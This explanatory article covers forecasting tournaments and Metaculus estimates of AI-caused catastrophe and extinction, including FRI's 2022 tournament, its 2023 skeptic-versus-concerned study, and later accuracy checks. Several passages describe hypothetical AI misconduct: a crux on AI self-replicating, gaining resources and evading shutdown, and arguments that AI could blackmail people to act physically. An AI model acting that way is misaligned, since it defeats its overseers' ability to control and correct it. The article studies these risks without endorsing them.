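# What superforecasters and forecasting institutions show about predicting AI catastrophe

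## What did the 2022 tournament ask, and what did it find about AI?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition in which 169 people estimated how likely artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers were to kill much or all of humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies methods of prediction, ran it from June through October 2022. Roughly half were specialists, either in one of the risks or in existential risk generally. The other half were superforecasters, who had outperformed nearly all their rivals in earlier competitions about elections, prices and conflicts. The AI specialists' estimates of the risk from AI were several times higher than the superforecasters', and four months of argument barely changed the gap.

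### Superforecasters and scoring

People often cite a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the finding that experts' predictions frequently do no better than random guessing. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that the study had no formal competition with public winners and losers, so participants had little reason to do their best. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, held such a competition from 2011 through 2013. Questions in these tournaments asked who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost or whether protests would break out in a given country, and the answers were known within a year or two. Entrants who kept doing well over time became known as superforecasters.

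A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 80% to an election win that happens and 10% to a coup that does not, the scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, for an average of 0.025. Answering 50% to every question always gives a score of 0.25.

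Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a person believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, their expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call rules with this property "proper".

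A forecast about 2100 can't be scored yet, and few people will work harder now for a small bonus paid that far in the future. Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. If humanity is extinct by then, nobody will be able to score the forecasts. If it survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.38% chance will score about 0.00001 and one who gave it 3% will score 0.0009, a difference far too small to tell skill from luck.

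### How the tournament worked

Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, applied for the grant in the summer of 2021. Karger described the project in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published a table of personal risk estimates in his book *The Precipice*, and many people were quoting it because nothing broader was available. Other estimates used definitions that ranged from AI having some bad effect to AI killing everyone. The team therefore spent about six months on definitions. For the XPT, they defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and AI extinction as AI causing human extinction or reducing the world population below 5,000.

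FRI recruited the superforecasters with help from Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company. According to Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with FRI, these superforecasters had either been given that label in a 2015 study or ranked at the top of the company's later tournaments. FRI found experts by advertising and by contacting academic departments, research labs and organisations working on existential risk. More than 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history.

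Karger calls the participants a convenience sample. The sample leaned towards effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent cause. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to figures quoted in readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. But selection may also have excluded the most worried experts, who may have had no time for a four-month exercise. Three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

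FRI's publications give different sizes for the two groups. Hadshar, whose post with FRI gives the AI results in most detail, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table counts 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The journal version of the results also supports Williams's figures. It reports that 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed every stage, according to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of the paper's versions. With starting groups of 89 and 80, the dropout rates would be 19% and 51%, the same rates that readers of the announcement cite. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the "domain expert" figures for AI come from them alone.

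The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and all could revise their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts now argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams, and its members made their final changes.

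Every participant had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Together they wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning. Each team summarized the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones.

FRI gave cash prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. It also set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to reward accurate short-run forecasts under a proper scoring rule. For 2050 and 2100 forecasts, it instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say.

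Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had set out the reasoning a few months earlier in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. Teams asked about the chance of an engineered pandemic within 25 years, for example, cannot confer, but both can study pandemics. Each team's best guess at the truth then becomes its best guess at the other's answer, and neither team gains by departing from it alone. Both teams might also settle on a lazy or prearranged number, so the rules have to make collusion and low-effort guessing impractical.

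Some evidence suggests that this works on questions with known answers. Karger described an experiment with 1,500 members of the public, in which 500 were unpaid, 500 were paid for accuracy and 500 were paid for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group. But how well the method works depends on whose forecasts people have to predict. In the XPT, participants predicted the forecasts of both the superforecasters and the experts, and only the superforecasters had been chosen for their accuracy.

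Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, but according to Karger, participants could earn money only for their predictions about other people. They stated their own beliefs separately, without payment, and the published medians are mainly these unpaid beliefs.

### The AI forecasts

Hadshar gives the following medians from the end of the tournament.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
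|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe is between five and six times as high. The ratios are far larger at earlier dates, with extinction at 200 by 2030 and 37 by 2050, although ratios between numbers as small as 0.0001% and 0.02% deserve little trust.

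Whether the ratio or the difference between the forecasts matters more depends on how they are used. The ratio matters when calculating expected deaths, because a probability eight times as high gives eight times as many expected deaths. The difference matters to a government that wants the risk of catastrophe below 5%, because the superforecasters put the risk below that level and the experts put it at more than twice that level.

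The two groups are closer on how likely an AI catastrophe is to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes would lead to extinction according to the superforecasters, and 25% according to the experts, though this is only a rough guide to what individuals think. Most of the gap is therefore about whether AI would kill on a vast scale at all. Participants who doubted extinction pointed to the logistics of killing everyone, and said an AI would have little reason to put great effort into hunting down the millions of people in remote places.

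The same participants forecast other dangers, which gives the AI numbers some scale. These are the medians for 2100.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists in that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | about 0.5% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% | 1.01% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | about 0.004% |

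The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. Although their estimates for AI were low, they ranked it above every other single cause of extinction in the table. When FRI asked them how to divide extra money between the risks, they gave AI the largest share.

The pathogen row rests on the weakest evidence. FRI feared that open discussion of these questions might generate dangerous ideas, so it asked them in separate surveys before and after the main tournament, where participants didn't debate their forecasts or give written reasons. The specialist figure comes from only seven people.

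Specialists in nuclear and biological risk also gave higher figures than the superforecasters, so the eightfold ratio on AI is not unusual, but the gap on AI stands out for its size in percentage points. The groups agreed almost exactly on risks such as asteroids, where the historical record provides a base rate, and disagreed where there is no such record. Karger takes the agreement as evidence against the idea that experts overstate small probabilities in general.

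### How much of the gap is about timing

A forecaster might give a low probability of extinction by 2100 simply because they expect powerful AI to come late. FRI's survey after the tournament partly tests this. Participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070, meaning AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labour or that transforms the world to a comparable degree. On that assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 among 78 superforecasters was 1%, up from the 0.225% the same people gave in the tournament. Among the roughly two dozen AI experts who replied, the median rose from 2% to 6%.

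The experts' estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters', and six times when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. Suppose that AI could cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrived by 2070. Each group's overall estimate is then its probability of AGI by 2070 multiplied by its probability of extinction given AGI by then. The superforecasters' estimates of 0.225% overall and 1% given AGI imply a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070, and the experts' estimates of 2% and 6% imply 33%. The experts' probability of AGI by 2070 is thus only about one and a half times the superforecasters', so under this supposition, disagreement about when AGI will arrive accounts for only a small part of the gap.

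How quickly events unfold after AGI arrives seems to matter more. With the deadline for extinction moved to 2200, and AGI still assumed by 2070, the superforecasters went to 3% and the experts to 7%, little more than a twofold difference. The superforecasters appear to expect any harm from AGI to take longer.

The groups also disagreed about economic effects. The experts' median date for advanced AI, defined by a list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%. When both groups were asked to assume growth of that size by 2070, instead of AGI, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3% and the superforecasters' was 1%.

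These samples are small, and the questions differed. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked for the probability of human extinction given AGI, without naming a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was already 1%, so some of the apparent rise from 0.225% to 1% may come from the change of question.

### Why good predictors of others gave lower risks

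In both groups, participants who did well on reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, 16 people, put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts. Superforecasters as a group also outscored the experts. If people who are better at predicting other forecasters' answers are also better at predicting events, these results are a reason to favour the lower estimates.

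A more mundane explanation could account for the pattern on its own. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the tournament's results, found that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range AI forecasts. Someone who puts extinction at 20% and assumes that others are half as worried will predict 10% for a group whose median is 0.38%. Someone who puts it at 0.01% and assumes that everyone else agrees will miss by less than half a percentage point. If errors are measured in percentage points, the worried forecaster does far worse, whatever the true level of danger.

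The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) cautions that the superforecasters did better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equal at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know what their friends think. That would not explain why high-scoring experts were less worried too, but five people are too few to settle the matter. Accuracy on real events has not supported the less worried forecasters so far either, since FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no link between accuracy on the questions that have since resolved and beliefs about long-run risk.

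### The outside evaluation

The Unjournal (2024), an organisation that publishes open reviews of research, released two evaluations of FRI's working paper that summer. *Deep Analysis* lists the reviewers' main criticisms. The statistical ones were that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that FRI had neither carried out formal inference nor estimated dependence, and that its way of combining forecasts was unsuitable. FRI's intervals show how much the group's median might shift with a different draw of participants. They leave out how unsure each participant was, and the participants' forecasts were not independent because they had argued in teams for months.

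The reviewers also questioned the choice of experts, the lack of training for participants and the handling of dropouts. They wondered whether showing participants earlier forecasts had pulled their answers towards those numbers. Karger concedes that the dropouts make it hard to measure how far opinions moved, but he doubts that they distorted the final medians, because those who stayed hardly changed their minds.

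The most serious criticism is that answers about very rare events can depend on how the question is asked, and FRI's own data support it. FRI put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians. When FRI showed them eight or ten events with known small probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. In a follow-up, FRI removed the least likely of the reference events, and several people chose the lowest number still available. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. The effect is probably weaker for superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, and for experts, many of whom already had settled views. As of the 2024 interview, FRI had not tested either group, and even a much weaker effect could be larger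 than the eightfold gap between them.

The journal version made the data available but kept the statistical approach, according to *Deep Analysis*. It also added a comparison with the Delphi method, an older technique in which experts revise their estimates anonymously over several rounds. After the first stage of the XPT, participants could know whose forecast they were reading. The article concedes this may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private.

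## Why did months of argument leave the two groups apart?

Critics of the XPT doubted that its two sides had argued properly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes three of them. Damien Laird wrote in a post-mortem that team engagement seemed to decline during the tournament, with fewer comments and messages. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, so the superforecasters may never have heard the best case for concern.

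If any of these explanations is right, well-informed people should come closer to agreeing when they argue for longer. FRI had run a second study testing this before Alexander and McCluskey published their criticisms in July 2023.

### A smaller study with more argument

The study, which took place in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents, often with a neutral umpire, try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. FRI published the full report in March 2024, and Tetlock's October 2025 CV lists a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*.

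FRI recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. FRI found them first through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and then through a wider search among effective altruists and AI researchers.

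The funder therefore helped choose one side. That is a sensible way to find strong advocates, which McCluskey thought the XPT lacked, but it makes the concerned group a poor sample of AI researchers in general. And because FRI picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the two groups doesn't show how far apart superforecasters and experts usually are.

The main question, which also differed from the XPT's, was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people were alive or world output was below $1 trillion a year.

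The participants debated on a private forum for eight weeks, and every two weeks each had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for questions that might change their minds. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question sessions with outside specialists. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

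The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even that fall had little to do with the debate. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest forecast, and the person in that position lowered their forecast from 25% to 20% because people were taking AI risk more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to react. If that participant had not moved, the median would have stayed at 25%.

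Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the political and public response to AI, and only one, who went from 65% to 55%, explicitly credited the project's discussions. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. By the end, the highest forecast among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, so the two groups' forecasts still did not overlap.

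### Did they understand each other?

In a closing survey, FRI asked every participant for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported the skeptics' main points, that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The skeptics in turn reported the concerned group's arguments that progress was fast, that controlling advanced AI was a hard technical problem, and that competition would make developers careless.

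The Forecasting Research Institute's report calls this "moderate" evidence against the critics' explanations in its summary and "strong" evidence in its conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, because the researchers compared the lists themselves, without a scored test, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. A reader of the institute's online summary also noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, which was that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

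The study tests Alexander's explanation better than it tests the opposite one, that experts have spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics. The skeptics did the extra reading and put in more than twice as many hours as the other group, but they hardly changed their views.

Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars often had new experimental results to react to, while the participants in FRI's study mostly had each other's arguments.

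### Cruxes and the value of information

Perhaps the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To find out, FRI looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. FRI and the participants proposed about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of these and about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

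A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and matters to the forecast. FRI combined these two qualities in a measure called value of information. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she will raise her estimate to 28% if that happens. Her two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 20%, so if it does not happen, her estimate must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

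Write *u* for her present estimate, *c* for the chance of the crux, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ for her estimates if it does or does not happen. The value of information is

*c* · D(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) · D(*u*₀, *u*), where D(*a*, *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. Here it is the improvement Alice should expect in her logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0080 for the move to 28% and 0.0027 for the move to 15.7%. Their average, weighted by 0.35 and 0.65, is about 0.0045.

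That number means little alone, so FRI compares it with the maximum, which is the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, the maximum is 0.217. Alice's crux captures about 2% of that, which makes it a good crux by the study's standards.

Someone who starts at 0.1% can't expect to move far. Their later estimates have to average out at 0.1%, so the chance of rising to 1% or more can be at most one in ten, and the chance of reaching the concerned group's 20% at most one in 200. Anyone who thinks such a rise is more likely than that should raise their estimate now. One skeptic realized this during the project, after saying there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic concluded that the forecast was too low and multiplied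 it by ten.

The table gives median answers for six of the cruxes. Before any of them, the two groups' medians were 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
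| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The two groups would change their minds in response to different evidence. The concerned participants cared most about progress in making AI safe and the views of people working on it, while the skeptics needed to see lethal technologies or AI actually seeking power. Faster US growth, a favourite topic in public debate, had no value of information for the median member of either group.

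The first row shows the best shared crux. It concerns METR (then called ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Pairing each skeptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, this question, in its short or detailed version, was expected to narrow the pair's disagreement most.

Even so, resolving this question would not narrow the gap by much. Rosenberg and colleagues use the median pair as an example, a skeptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If an evaluator finds the three abilities, the skeptic rises to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, which widens the gap. If nobody finds them by the end of 2030, the concerned participant drops to 19.4% and the gap shrinks from 22.7 points to about 19. FRI combines the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that the abilities are found, which makes the expected gap about 21.7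 points, one point smaller than at the start. FRI's official figure, calculated on a logarithmic scale, is a reduction of 5.35%.

Everything the world learns by 2030 could still close more than 5% of the gap. FRI never asked what people would think if several cruxes came true together. Many of them probably would, since an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to write and release other AI software. There may also be better cruxes that nobody thought of.

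The conditional forecasts are shaky. One crux asked about two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median risk estimate given those disasters was 37% in ten-minute forecasts, but 17% after about an hour's work on the question, which is below the group's original unconditional forecast. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would hardly change their views, but several then lowered their forecasts because of the political response that spring.

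### Which cruxes have come true

The crux about mathematics was whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any unsolved problem from Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. An AI would count as responsible if Open Philanthropy researchers judged that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it.

That has happened. On 8 September 2026, Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, and a formal check in the programming language Lean confirmed the proof. The method relies on an ingredient that many experts had not imagined as part of the problem, but the problem "as written, is solved", according to Scientific American.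 OpenAI will not claim the prize, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported, but the crux required only a solution.

The skeptics had given such a proof a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%. Both groups had said it would hardly change their views. Its value of information was zero for the median skeptic and 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. If anything, the concerned group expected to be slightly less worried after such a proof. Their 2023 answers suggest that one of the most striking AI results so far should barely change their disagreement.

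But FRI asked only whether it would happen by 2030. An answer in 2026 is stronger evidence of fast progress than the same answer in 2029 would have been, and the skeptics give low estimates partly because they expect dangerous AI to take a long time. The early date may matter more to them than the proof itself, and the conditional forecasts can't measure that.

Several other cruxes cannot be settled yet because of how FRI worded them. The crux about superforecasters needs a new survey in 2030, the one about US growth needs data for the whole period, and two about public opinion depend on polls dated 1 January 2030. The replication crux can be answered "yes" at any time, but "no" only after 31 December 2030.

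A "yes" also requires METR or a similar project to conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment, based on real-world demonstrations or close simulations. An AI resisting shutdown in an artificial test would not be enough, because it would meet at most one of the three conditions. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that one version of the shutdown condition was much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware, and that it would require a team of human engineers.

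### Longer horizons and wider harms

Both groups thought powerful AI was probably coming. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450 and three of the 11 skeptics said never.

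Skeptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. The concerned group expected human-level AI to speed up its own development, and thought such AI could act in the physical world through computer networks or by paying or blackmailing people.

At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of AI-caused harms over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, and median human well-being below 4 out of 10.

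| When one of these harms first occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the concerned group puts the chance of serious harm at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. FRI presents this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree largely about timing and which outcomes count.

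For harm before 2100, the wider definition cuts the ratio between the groups' estimates from more than 150 to less than five, but it leaves them 27 percentage points apart, more than the 20 points between their final estimates of existential catastrophe. Only the longer horizon brings the groups close in percentage points.

The two groups may also be thinking of different disasters. Of these harms, the skeptics gave the highest probability by 2100 (4%) to people using AI to make life miserable, for instance through a surveillance state. The concerned group gave its highest (12%) to AI intentionally causing extinction. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead.

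### Worldviews or a search for confirmation

FRI's fourth explanation is that the groups disagree about more than AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

Both sides also reasoned about long chains of events, but in opposite directions. If five things must all go wrong for humanity to die out, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 3%. If five things must all go right for humanity to survive, each with the same 50% chance, the probability of survival is about 3%. The answer depends on which outcome a person treats as the default, and a debate about AI capabilities may never address that choice.

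The cruxes give this explanation some support. Apart from a question about economic growth by 2070, each group's most informative crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If they learned that leading AI safety researchers had halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs.

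One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summary objected that a worldview should show up on other subjects too. If the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments only about AI, that could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another commenter replied that people who predict a break with history have to argue from theory, whatever kind of argument they generally prefer, because precedent is against them. FRI did not ask either group about any other subject, so its data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

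In their journal article on the XPT, Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when their forecasts won't be tested soon. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had instead weighed the evidence methodically and updated as probability theory requires. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

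We would also expect that pattern from people who sincerely believe that AI is fairly safe now and will become very dangerous later. The lack of movement is not very surprising either, because perfectly rational people who start with different assumptions will stay apart if they receive little new evidence, and arguments on a forum are not much evidence about 2100. The 2023 study is also slight evidence against a strong version of the confirmation story, since every concerned participant who changed their forecast moved towards the skeptics, three of them in response to events in the world.

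The two studies make it unlikely that the groups disagreed mainly because they did not know each other's arguments. They do not show whether the groups started from different assumptions or looked for confirmation of what they already believed, since either would lead people to argue for months without changing their minds. If the cause is a general worldview, the same people should split in the same way over other long-range questions that depend on theory, whereas if people keep confirming their beliefs because they get no feedback, the gap should narrow on questions that will soon be scored. The groups in the XPT did often agree about near-term AI developments, but people who expect the danger to come later would agree about those too.

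## What does Metaculus predict, and how accurate have all these forecasters been?

FRI recorded its participants' opinions over a few months. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, keeps questions open for decades, and its thousands of users can add or change their answers at any time. Its estimates of AI risk have changed a lot since 2022, partly because of events and partly because a few dozen people can shift them.

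### How Metaculus combines forecasts

For each question, Metaculus publishes a community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The site orders the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√*n*. On a question with 241 forecasters, the newest 20 carry half the weight. The median can therefore change in response to news before people who answered years ago update their forecasts, but a few newcomers can also shift it substantially.

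The site has also calculated a "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to users with good records and moves the combined figure closer to 0% or 100% to correct for common biases.

### From global catastrophe to near extinction

In October 2018, a Metaculus user called Tamay began the *Ragnarök Question Series*. It starts with *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), which counts a fall of that size within any five-year period, from any cause. Other questions ask whether an AI failure would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened, and whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. Tamay's post about the results, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, calls that last outcome "(near) extinction" and allows 25 years for it.

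| Question | October 2024 | Latest | Forecasters, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years, by 2100? | 30% | 35% | 413 |
| If so, will AI be the cause? | 37% | 25% | 468 |
| If AI is the cause, will at least 95% of people die? | 68% | 30% | 329 |
| Product of the three | 7.5% | 2.6% | |

The 35% dates from late 2025, and the other two recent figures come from a Metaculus listing of June 2026. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives a chance of almost 9% that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100. This is between the 2.13% forecast by the XPT's superforecasters and the 12% forecast by its AI experts. Multiplying by 30% as well gives 2.6% for near extinction. The XPT has no comparable figure, because it defines extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and a 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive.

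Most of the drop from 7.5% to 2.6% comes from the question about 95% of people dying. In October 2024, Tamay's question had 226 forecasters and a median of 68%. By the time 241 people had answered, the median was 45%. If nobody else had changed their answer, the 15 newcomers would have held about two fifths of the weight. The median was 22% in August 2025 and later rose to 30%. Forecasters are also deeply split on this question. When the median was 45%, the middle half of the answers ranged from 13% to 86%. A median with few answers near it can jump when several people join on one side.

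The three questions also have different respondents. One person can multiply their own three answers, since each probability assumes the events before it, but the product of three groups' medians may match nobody's opinion. In 2025, the middle half of answers ranged from 10% to 60% on Tamay's question about a catastrophe and from 10% to 67% on Metaculus' question about AI as the cause. Multiplying the low ends of the middle half for all three questions gives a 0.13% chance of near extinction by AI, and multiplying the high ends gives 34%.

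Asking directly does not remove the problem. Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* uses the XPT's threshold, and in January 2025 its 44 forecasters had a median of 1% but a mean of 19.1%. Several must have given very high probabilities, which the median does not reflect. jzima's *Human extinction by 2100* (2017), which covers every cause, also stood at 1% in October 2025. Either users think AI is almost the only thing that could cause extinction or, more likely, different people answered the two questions.

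Extinction would also leave nobody to collect the site's points, so one user joked that the best strategy is to give the lowest probability allowed. Another, commenting on Tamay's post, put the chance that a forecaster would be alive in 2100, with Metaculus still running and points still worth having, at about one in 10,000. At those odds, points give forecasters very little incentive either to go low or to be accurate.

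Forecasts that weight users by their records are not always low. In June 2022, as the XPT was starting, the Metaculus prediction for an AI catastrophe was 3.06%, close to the superforecasters' figure in that tournament. By September 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, it had roughly doubled to 6.16%. The skeptics in FRI's 2023 study had also seen GPT-4, but their estimates hardly changed.

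### How the tournament's forecasters have done

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 XPT questions whose answers were known by then. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

Three of the AI questions were about standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

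| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results come from one burst of progress in language models, and someone who failed to foresee that burst would miss all of them. The evidence for the experts is therefore closer to a single surprise, to which they gave two and a half times the superforecasters' probability. Across the four results, the experts' probabilities were between two and four times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence.

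By contrast, both the superforecasters and the experts were too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

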